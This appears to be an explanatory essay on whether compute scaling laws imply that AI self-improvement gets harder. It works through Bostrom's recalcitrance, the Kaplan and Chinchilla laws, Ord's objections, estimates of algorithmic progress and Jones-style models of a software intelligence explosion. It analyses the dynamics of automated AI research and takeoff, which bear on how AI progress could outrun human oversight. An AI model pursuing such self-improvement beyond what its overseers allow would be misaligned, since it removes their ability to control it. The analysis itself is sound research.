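# Whether training-compute scaling laws describe the recalcitrance of AI self-improvement

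## Why do training-compute scaling laws suggest that AI self-improvement gets harder?

Recalcitrance is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for how much a system resists improvement. He used it in *Superintelligence* (2014) to analyze what happens once an AI can help design its successors. A better AI may be a better AI researcher, and may therefore produce the next improvement sooner. An intelligence explosion is the runaway form of this loop, and a takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machines to vastly superhuman ones. Whether the loop runs away depends on whether each generation's added skill at improving AI outweighs any increase in difficulty as the easy improvements run out.

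Bostrom had no measurements of how fast improving an AI gets harder. Scaling laws, which the field has had since 2020, look like such a measurement. They are fitted formulas that predict how a model's error falls as developers spend more computation on training it, and they imply that each equal gain requires several times more computation than the last. Some people take this as evidence that AI self-improvement must get harder as it proceeds. Whether that follows depends on which quantities the formulas relate.

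### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom expresses the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving the system, whether it comes from the AI itself, the project that runs it or the wider world. Bostrom calls the formula merely qualitative until someone specifies how to quantify its terms. It is closer to a definition of recalcitrance than to a discovery, since recalcitrance is simply the effort divided by the resulting rate of improvement. The formula does show that rising recalcitrance does not by itself prevent a fast takeoff, because effort may rise faster.

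Bostrom gives two illustrative cases, and recalcitrance does not rise in either. In the first, recalcitrance stays constant and the AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence, so growth is exponential. In the second, recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. Outside effort alone doubles the system's capacity every 18 months until the AI's own contribution matches it. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, and capacity grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months.

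He also splits recalcitrance into parts. He thinks the difficulty of improving algorithms is hard to predict, and could be very low if a single missing insight had been holding back progress. He expects low recalcitrance for content (stored knowledge, skill libraries and databases, roughly what engineers now call data) if an AI reaches human level before it has read the internet. Today's language models are different because they learn from internet text from the start. He also expects low recalcitrance for hardware, at least in the short term, because twice the funding buys twice the computers. But he mostly has in mind running more copies of a finished AI, or running it faster. Scaling laws bear on whether extra computing power would also make each mind better, which he calls a "less straightforward" case and doesn't pursue.

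### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Its loss is the average penalty for those predictions, where each penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Raising e to the power of the loss gives the perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. A loss of 6 corresponds to a perplexity of about 400, and a loss of 3 to a perplexity of about 20.

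Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how loss depends on scale. They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, ranging from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, in the quantity of data and in the compute, as long as the other factors were not in short supply. For compute, with a model of the best size for each budget, the fit was

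L = k ÷ C^0.05

where L is the loss, C the training compute and k a constant. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude in compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered by comparison: the ratio of its width to its depth could vary fortyfold and the loss would move by a few percent. The trend could not go on for ever, Kaplan and colleagues noted, because it has to flatten out before the loss reaches zero.

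Because the exponent is only 0.05, the loss falls slowly as compute grows. Twice the compute lowers the loss by about 3 percent, and ten times the compute lowers it by about 11 percent. To halve the loss, C^0.05 must double, so C must rise by a factor of 2^(1/0.05), which is 2^20, or about a million. Halving the loss again requires another factor of a million, for a trillion in all.

If one counts gains in equal steps of loss instead of equal percentages, each step requires a larger multiple of compute than the last. Under this formula, a developer has to double the compute to lower the loss from 3.0 to 2.9, multiply it by 2.8 to go from 2.0 to 1.9, and multiply it by four to go from 1.5 to 1.4.

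Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised the picture. They trained over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and asked how a developer with a fixed budget should divide it between a bigger model and more text. Their formula has a separate term for each:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The term A/N^α is the loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the loss from its limited training. E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal predictor would have because natural text is partly unpredictable.

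Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues advised making the model 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times longer, while Hoffmann and colleagues advised scaling both equally, by about 3.2 times each. Hoffmann's group traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the model and which developers lower during a run. Kaplan's 2020 study used the same learning-rate schedule for all its runs, so it understated how well a model could do when the schedule was planned for a shorter run. This biased the comparison towards large models trained on little text.

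Google DeepMind tested the new advice by training a model called Chinchilla. Its earlier model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute budget, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and it beat Gopher on a large range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

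The floor E changes what the million-fold figure means. Under the 2022 formula, when a developer divides the budget in the best way, the two reducible terms shrink at the same rate as compute grows. The loss becomes

L = E + K ÷ C^γ, with γ = αβ/(α + β)

where K is another constant. If E already makes up more than half of a model's loss, no amount of compute will halve the total. The part above the floor, on the other hand, may be cheaper to cut than the 2020 exponent suggests. Take α and β both at 0.3, purely as an illustration: γ is then 0.15, and halving the excess loss costs about a hundred times the compute. That is still a steep price. It is a long way from a million.

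There is more reason to doubt the exact numbers than the general shape. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the data behind Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 fit, disputes their reported confidence intervals. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, points out that slopes differ between experimental regimes and advises treating a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a universal theorem.

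These results describe models from 2020 and 2022. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, has kept improving since then. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's loss figures, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) then calculated that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The figures track loss by date, not by compute, so they do not give a new scaling exponent.

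### Training, experiments, inference

The C in these formulas stands for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It does not include experiment compute or inference compute. Experiment compute, on which AI companies also spend heavily, is used for research runs that test ideas and do not produce a released model. Inference compute is used to run trained models, including models that do research.

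A company with a given stock of chips has to divide it among these uses, so a choice about one affects the others. Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens of text per parameter minimises the loss for a fixed amount of training compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now often go far beyond that ratio, using extra compute to train a small model because it takes less compute to run.

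This does not yet account for better training methods. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so if researchers find a way to match last year's model with a third of the operations, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this as a shift in the curve of capability against training compute. A better method moves the whole curve to the left, because every level of capability now takes less compute. For example, Chinchilla outperformed Gopher with the same amount of training compute because its designers had learned how to use it better.

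Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If companies use four times as much physical compute as a year ago, and better methods need only a third as much compute to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown twelvefold. A model trained this year is then as good as one trained with last year's methods on twelve times last year's compute.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) distinguishes training compute from experiment compute in its forecasting model. In its equations, an AI's capability depends on effective compute, which training compute increases directly. Experiment compute instead drives growth in algorithmic efficiency. Someone who calls both "compute" can easily misapply a result about one to the other.

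### From the curve to the claim about self-improvement

The worry that diminishing returns to computing will hold AI back is older than scaling laws. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern answers a version based on complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. For many algorithms, the work grows so fast that a problem only a few times larger becomes impractical to solve, and critics of AI risk concluded that AI would stay weak. Gwern objects that this conclusion relies on many questionable premises and ignores how valuable even a small advantage in intelligence can be. Scaling laws gave the worry a new basis in exponents that researchers had measured on real models.

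The clearest statement of how bad those exponents are comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Ord turns the 2020 formula around. Define accuracy as one divided by the loss, so that halving the loss means doubling the accuracy. The required compute then grows as the 20th power of accuracy:

C = k·a^20

The power is about 11 for data and about 13 for the number of parameters. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it requires grow as a power of its size, and intractable if they grow exponentially. A 20th power counts as tractable by this standard, but Ord is not reassured, because the powers that come up in practice are rarely higher than 3.

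Ord reads the original graphs the same way. On the compute graph, the loss falls from 6 to 3 while compute rises from 10^−7 to 10^−1 in the paper's units, a factor of a million. The line looks like a steady decline only because both axes are logarithmic and stretched to fit the frame. In OpenAI's published chart for its model o1, accuracy on a mathematics contest for strong high-school students rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. The jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 were easy to notice, but each new model took about 70 times as much compute as the one before, and Ord remarks that in most fields one would certainly hope to see a difference after such an increase in resources.

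Ord adds that the 2022 results look even worse, because their curve bends away from a straight line, which implies that the compute required grows faster than any fixed power of accuracy. This point is weaker than the others, because a floor under the loss would bend the curve in the same way, and that floor comes from the unpredictability of text. A model's failure to predict unpredictable text is not a case of diminishing returns in any sense that matters for its abilities.

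Practical tests show a pattern similar to that in the loss curves. In an older analysis, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, looked at how often AI-written programs worked. Raising the computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the pass rate from about 65 to about 75 percent. By the same projection, a billion dollars would raise it to about 80 percent, and a trillion dollars to only 90. Record pass rates had already passed those figures when CSET wrote, because users had found more inventive ways to use existing models.

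The argument about self-improvement takes these diminishing returns and adds something to them. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. The capability of an AI model follows the training-compute scaling law.
2. Under that law, equal gains in capability cost multiplied amounts of compute.
3. AI self-improvement consists of buying such gains with compute.
4. So the recalcitrance of AI self-improvement rises as the AI improves.

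Ord defends the second step. He accepts the first for technical measures of quality, though he thinks real-world impact may scale much better than those measures. The third step and the conclusion come from people who apply his reading of the curves to takeoff. Ord does say that better algorithms only lower the constant in front of the curve, but he also thinks AI systems may become capable enough to search for algorithmic breakthroughs themselves. They could then climb through "some number of floors of recursive self-improvement" before the process tops out. That view is hard to reconcile with the third step.

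If one grants the premises, the conclusion follows with some force. Putting Ord's formula into Bostrom's shows how much, although neither of them makes the calculation. Treat optimization power as the amount of compute that the system adds to its training each day. When the system's accuracy is a, the formula C = k·a^20 puts the price of a little more accuracy at 20k·a^19 units of compute per unit gained. That price is the recalcitrance:

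rate of change in a = compute added per day ÷ (20k·a^19)

Each doubling of accuracy multiplies the recalcitrance by 2^19, or about 524,000. If the AI supplies all the effort, in proportion to its accuracy, as in Bostrom's example of exponential growth, then instead of exploding, accuracy grows only as the 19th root of time. Every doubling takes about half a million times as long as the one before it. To keep accuracy growing by a steady percentage, the system would have to increase the compute it buys each day as the 20th power of its accuracy.

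That requirement is more plausible than it may seem. Ord himself thinks financial returns may climb very quickly with technical quality, in which case each model could earn enough to pay for a much more expensive successor until power, chips or data ran short. The apparent steepness also depends on how capability is measured. The same million-fold increase in compute that halves the loss, from 6 to 3, cuts the perplexity by a factor of twenty.

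The first premise also has a problem, because loss describes only part of what makes a model capable. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he adds that it does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems by practice and reward. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz observes that pretraining loss differed little in OpenAI's figures between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concludes that the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining. Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement.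 Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out.

A defender of the argument can accept much of this. Reinforcement learning also uses compute, and the o1 chart suggests that its returns diminish too, so the defender could restate the first premise in terms of a broader law and keep the rest. With a different measure, recalcitrance would rise less steeply, but it wouldn't necessarily stop rising. Critics therefore usually accept the curves and dispute the third premise, that self-improvement consists of using compute to increase capability.

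## What do training-compute scaling laws leave out?

A scaling law describes how a model's performance changes when developers change the scale of training and keep the method the same. The main results of the 2020 study all came from transformers of one general design trained on one kind of text, so its exponent is specific to that method. The law estimates how much compute a developer would need to train a better model if research did not improve the method.

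Between one large training run and the next, researchers at every leading AI company change the network's design, the training procedure and the training text, so the new model lies on a different scaling curve from the old one. More compute alone would only move it along the old curve. For example, gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but Epoch AI reports that it does substantially better on MMLU. A scaling law for GPT-3 could not have predicted that gain, because the amount of compute was about the same.

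The usual reply to the argument from diminishing returns is that an AI improving AI would do what human researchers do, which is largely to look for better methods, so self-improvement would not consist only of adding compute. In Bostrom's terms, the scaling law measures recalcitrance against one kind of effort, increasing training compute. Finding better methods takes researchers' time and experiments, and the exponent of 0.05 contains no information about how much. The amount needed for each further gain could rise more slowly or more quickly than the compute needed for gains from scaling. The reply removes one reason to expect self-improvement to slow down, but expecting it to speed up requires separate evidence.

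Training-compute laws also leave out software that reduces the compute needed to run finished models. If engineers halve the compute a model needs for an hour of work, a company can run twice as many automated researchers on the chips it already has, even though the training curve has not changed.

### Progress that extra compute does not explain

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency as a residual. They take the improvement in AI models over some period, subtract what extra compute would have produced with the old methods, and credit the remainder to software. Economists measure technological progress in much the same way, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital don't explain.

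An AI company can measure its efficiency gains fairly directly, because it has scaling curves for its own methods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25. According to the 2025 curve, the 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model. The new methods used about a third of that, so efficiency has roughly tripled. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from calculations like this one. Growing compute can inflate the result if some methods help only in larger runs.

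Outsiders rarely have such curves, so they have to infer the shift from published models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did so by adding time to the Chinchilla formula. They replaced the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with "effective" quantities that grow every year even when the real ones stay fixed:

N_eff = N·e^(a·t) and D_eff = D·e^(b·t)

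Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and a and b are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Ho's group estimated these rates from 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, based on how well they predicted Wikipedia articles and a standard collection of older text. The compute needed for a given score halved about every 8.4 months, falling by a factor of nearly three each year.

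If that rate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, and Ho and his co-authors attribute 60 to 95 percent of the improvement to scale. They treat the 22,000-fold figure with caution because no pair of models in their data shows a saving close to that large. The biggest single advance they could measure was the transformer, which was equivalent to about seven times the compute, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

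Text-prediction scores are a poor guide to recent models, which owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined results from 38 benchmarks and 179 models into one capability score, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They then related the score to compute with a simple line:

capability = k·ln(training compute) + b

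The slope k is the gain from extra compute when the recipe stays the same. It was estimated from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four models that share a recipe and differ in scale, and it averaged 0.168. The height b represents the quality of the methods, and among leading models it rose by 0.297 a year. At that slope, a year's rise in height is equivalent to multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so each year developers needed about a sixth of the previous year's compute to reach the same capability.

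The argument from scaling laws leaves out improvements in software. By the same calculation, leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year in total. If training compute had stayed fixed, better software alone would still have added about 0.3 units a year, more than half of the total. This estimate is very uncertain and could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5.

### From three times a year to ten

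Anson Ho, who led both studies, has since given a higher estimate of around tenfold a year once all training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50. The estimate appears in the Epoch AI essay that describes software progress as a shift in the curve. The essay also lists an estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, whose forecasting model separates training compute from experiment compute.

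| Estimate | Coverage | Method | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | Chinchilla formula with a time trend | 3x | 1.5x to 64x, after a later update |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | Statistical model | 3x | 2x to 40x |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pretraining, scored on benchmarks | Slope from LLaMA models, then the trend in height | 6x | 1x to 50x |
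| Anson Ho, 2026 | All training | Personal judgement from the literature | 10x | 2x to 50x |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. The 2024 estimate leaves out everything after pretraining and ends in 2023, before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to another estimate in the essay, early reasoning models alone were equivalent to a roughly tenfold reduction in compute on some science and mathematics tests. A figure for all training should therefore be higher, but companies publish too little about the compute they use after pretraining for outsiders to fit a trend to it.

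Much of the remaining variation in estimates of software progress comes from limited data. The Rosetta Stone study's estimate depends heavily on which LLaMA generation is used to set the slope of capability against compute. It is 4 times a year with LLaMA 2 and 20 times with LLaMA 3.1, because a shallower slope attributes less of the observed progress to compute and more to software. A rival method picks a level of capability and tracks the least compute any model has used to reach it. Its estimates can be badly wrong when there are few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, that is a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times.

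The statistical models also rest on assumptions that may be false. The 2024 study treats all developers at a given date as equally good at training models, and Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times lower. Developers may tune their models to the benchmarks, which would make software progress look faster than it is.

Ho finds the tenfold figure suspicious for another reason. If efficiency improved tenfold every year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient, although the two designs are not very different. Better training data may explain part of that gap, and another part may come from methods that save more compute at larger scales. The public evidence probably doesn't support an estimate more precise than "several times a year". Even the low end is enough for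 the reply, which only requires that the curve shift substantially between training runs.

### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Better evidence has started to come from inside the companies. On December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and public estimates had typically been too high. The operation count includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded that figure.

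Ord puts the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 operations. A Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations used less than five times as much. On the 2020 curve, five times the compute lowers the loss by about 8 percent. The comparison is rough, because it crosses two companies and relies on an outside estimate for GPT-4. But the gap between GPT-4 and the frontier models of 2026 is far too large to attribute to a fivefold increase in training compute.

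Kaplan's correction also affects outside estimates of efficiency. Analysts who overestimate how much compute a model used credit compute with some of the progress that software produced. Estimates for recent Claude models that relied on the inflated figures will therefore have understated the efficiency of Anthropic's methods.

Reinforcement learning accounts for some of the improvement that pretraining loss does not measure. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores that Kaplan gave on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, also with nearly identical losses, scored 130, 133 and 140.

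A law that relates pretraining compute to loss would have predicted almost none of these gains, though they still required compute. The discovery that reinforcement learning worked on language models gave developers a new way to improve models by adding compute, and they have been adding it ever since. The scores don't show how much of the gain came from the discovery and how much from the extra compute.

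The 2024 study attributed most of the progress up to 2023 to scale. This seems to contradict Kaplan, but both may be right about the periods they cover. Physical compute grew a million-fold in the earlier period. More recently, Epoch AI observed that capabilities had improved over a year in which training compute hardly grew.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is a claim about what researchers need to find better methods. It can be true of a company with modest training runs if the company uses most of its chips for other work, such as experiments.

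### Ord's objection about the constant

Ord took algorithmic progress into account when he described the scaling laws as a proof of poor scaling. In *The Scaling Paradox*, he cites an estimate that better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of about three each year, but he argues that this lowers only the constant in front of the formula. If a gain in quality required exponentially more compute last year, it still does. He adds that computer scientists do not consider an exponential-time algorithm much improved when its constant falls.

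He is right about any single improvement. With C = k·a^20, a method that cuts k to a third raises the accuracy a developer can afford by the 20th root of three, or 5.6 percent. But the estimates describe improvements that repeat every year. Suppose that k falls threefold each year while the compute C stays fixed. Then

a(t) = a(0)·3^(t/20)

and accuracy grows by 5.6 percent every year, doubling about every 12.6 years. The curve is as steep as ever, yet each doubling takes as long as the one before. When the AI could only buy compute, by contrast, each doubling took about half a million times as long as the last. The exponent of 20 makes progress slow, but it doesn't make progress slow down.

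Doubling accuracy, which takes a million times as much compute, is also a very large step. GPT-4 used only about 5,000 times as much compute as GPT-2. The 70-fold increase between successive GPT models is a more useful unit. If efficiency triples every year, software alone provides the equivalent of one such increase in just under four years. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, this takes about two years and five months, and if it grows tenfold, less than two years.

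The same reasoning applies to the steeper relation in OpenAI's o1 chart, where accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute. If the compute needed for a given accuracy falls by a constant factor each year, accuracy at a fixed amount of compute rises by an equal amount each year. The Rosetta Stone study treats capability the same way, with b rising at a roughly steady rate.

SAT solvers are evidence against Ord's comparison. They search for a way to make a long logical formula true, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Ho and colleagues describe a "time leap challenge" in which Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran solvers from 2019 on computers from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on modern computers. The new solvers on old computers solved about as many problems as the old solvers on new computers. Two decades of better software had therefore helped about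 as much as two decades of better hardware, even though the worst case remained exponential.

The shape of the curve may also change. Ho's group tried versions of their model in which the exponents changed over time, and these fitted the data about as well as the version they chose, so it is unclear from the historical data whether research has only lowered the constant. Ord thinks a larger change is possible. He notes that the human mind achieves general intelligence without reading an entire internet, so another learning architecture might give much stronger returns to scale.

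The objection still applies to how long the shifts can continue. Steady growth at fixed compute requires k to keep falling by the same factor every year. If each new threefold saving takes more research than the last, yearly growth will slow unless the research effort grows to match. The question of recalcitrance then becomes how much research each discovery takes, rather than the price of compute.

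### Better algorithms or better data

"Algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name for much of the residual. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that few recent changes in method had a massive effect and that most of the improvement came from better training data. By better data he means text closer to the tasks people want models to perform or, as he puts it cynically, closer to the evaluations.

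Millidge's main example compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's later Qwen3. He considers their architecture and training setup practically identical, but Qwen3 performs vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, whereas Qwen3's training data included huge amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply human-labelled data, each had revenue of around a billion dollars, most of it, as far as he can tell, from AI companies. Millidge admits that he is relying on experience in the field and gives no detailed evidence.

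Better data still shifts the curve. The D in the Chinchilla formula is a number of tokens, so a page of spam counts for as much as a page of a textbook, and the fitted constants hold only for the mixture of text that the experimenters used. The reply to the scaling-law argument therefore still holds if Millidge is right, but automated researchers would have to do a different kind of work.

Millidge proposed training old and new architectures on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports an experiment very close to this. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the experimenters took one public recipe for building a model and one public collection of text. They trained models using combinations of these recipes and texts, then scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.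 At 10^19 operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was worth 12 times the compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was worth 3.7 times.

That supports Millidge, at least for small models. The experimenters also conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent, but their own figures fit that conclusion less well. Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, while fully independent gains would have multiplied to about 44-fold. The yearly rate is also well below the usual threefold estimate. The experimenters suggest several reasons for this, including that some methods help only in larger runs and that different benchmarks would have given different numbers.

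Scale is the biggest reason for caution about the split between data and recipes. A run of 10^26 operations is ten million times larger than the largest in this experiment. Small models have little capacity, so the choice of training text matters a great deal, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. The experimenters also think that new recipes were mainly valuable for keeping very large training runs stable and affordable, which a small-scale test cannot measure.

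Whether automated researchers could supply better data depends on the kind of data. Selecting text looks easy to automate. Ryan Greenblatt, whom the experimenters quote, noted that many past improvements are of a sort that an AI could find by training models on different selections, comparing the results and keeping the best. But most of the text collections in the experiment are selections from the same scrape of the web, and there is a limit to how much choosing more carefully from it can help.

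Models can also write new training text, but some of the measured progress from this is less useful for self-improvement than it looks. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with about 3 percent of the training compute. The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability, but it does not by itself give a developer a model better than its best one.

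Practice environments for reinforcement learning are more promising. These are simulated websites, terminals and programming tasks in which a model acts and receives a reward. Building one mostly means writing software, and when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, the environment can teach a model things it couldn't have learned from its predecessors. Epoch AI's essay raises the possibility that better environments alone could drive a software intelligence explosion, though Ho doesn't know how far this could go.

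The case is weakest for data that companies now buy from doctors, scientists and other specialists, who write questions and worked answers for them. Millidge compares the practice to earlier expert systems, in which programmers tried to write down specialists' knowledge as rules. He thinks covering every human skill this way would be slow and extremely expensive, and unlikely to lead suddenly to superintelligence. An AI that already matched the specialists could write many of the answers itself. But it could not supply facts that nobody has recorded yet, such as the result of a new laboratory experiment, and progress that depends on those facts would still have to wait for people or machines to collect them.

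## When does software research speed itself up, and where does the scaling law enter?

As new ideas have become harder to find, AI companies have so far kept up mostly by hiring more researchers and buying more chips. If AI does the research, each discovery can also enlarge the workforce that looks for the next one, because better software lets the same chips do more work. Progress speeds up if that workforce grows faster than the remaining discoveries get harder to make.

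### The Jones equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation that relates research effort to technological progress. He had the productivity of whole economies in mind, but others have since applied it to computer chips, farming, medicine and software. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it in essentially this form:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

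A is the level of technology, here algorithmic efficiency. I is the research effort put into improving it, and θ is a constant.

The exponent λ describes how much the speed of progress increases with the number of researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. λ is usually lower than 1 because people working at the same time duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds progress up by only about 50 percent.

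The exponent β describes how quickly efficiency gains get harder to find. With β at 0.5, once efficiency has doubled, the same effort produces only 71 percent of the earlier growth rate. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that AI research has already used up some of its easiest gains. Researchers have removed duplicated text from scraped training data and corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training text, and they can't make either improvement again.

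The equation has the same structure as Bostrom's fraction. I^λ corresponds to optimization power and A^β to recalcitrance, here meaning resistance to research effort, not to extra compute. Whenever β is above zero, recalcitrance rises as software improves, so a fixed number of human researchers would make slower and slower progress. Jones attributed the steady growth of economies to a growing population, which kept increasing the supply of researchers.

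### When AI supplies the effort

Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency doubles, an hour of automated research takes half as much compute, so the same chips can run twice as many researchers. Research effort I is then proportional to A. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through this substitution, which turns the equation into

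growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. The literature usually states the threshold as a ratio, the returns to software research:

r = λ ÷ β

Progress accelerates when the ratio r is above 1. When research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast, so each doubling of cumulative research input brings r doublings of efficiency. Analysts can therefore estimate r from years in which humans did the research.

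Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a toy example. One AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips run two AIs. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the next two take 6 and 18 papers. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The pace would stay constant if the number of papers needed exactly doubled each time, because the workforce doubles too. The slowing case corresponds to an r of about 0.6, and the accelerating case to about 1.7.

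In the Jones equation, each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table below shows this for λ = 0.6 and a first doubling of six months.

| β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the eleventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 93% | 45 months | 3 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 100% | 60 months | 6 months |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 111% | 100 months | 17 months |

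With an r of 1.2, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold gain, take only 15 months less than they would under steady growth, which is not explosive. But each doubling takes less time than the last, and in the model all the later ones, infinitely many, fit into the next 45 months. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. There is presumably some limit to what software can do on a fixed set of chips, and r has to fall below 1 before progress reaches it.

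Progress can also be fast for a while with r below 1. Forethought considers a case in which r is 0.7 and software is doubling every month when AI takes over the research. Each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### More copies of the same model

The derivation assumed that better software produces more researchers of the same quality. The relevant quantity is then inference efficiency, the amount of research that a unit of inference compute yields. When it rises, a company gets more automated researchers without training a bigger model. The exponent of 0.05 from the 2020 scaling law therefore does not appear in this loop, and the training-compute curve can't show that the loop will fizzle, however steep it is.

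The starting workforce could be very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that if AI reaches expert level at running costs similar to today's, one leading developer's present chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands of researchers.

Ord objects to calling the result an intelligence explosion, since no model in it becomes more intelligent. He prefers "efficiency explosion" or "labour explosion". He also regards the result as something of a lower bound, because the automated researchers could work on making themselves smarter whenever that was more productive.

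Tadepalli doubts that having more researchers can make up for lower ability. If it could, he argues, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore divides research into many tasks, of which AI can do only some, and assumes that the tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Extra copies of the AI get more work done on the automated tasks, but humans must still do the rest, which increasingly limits overall progress.

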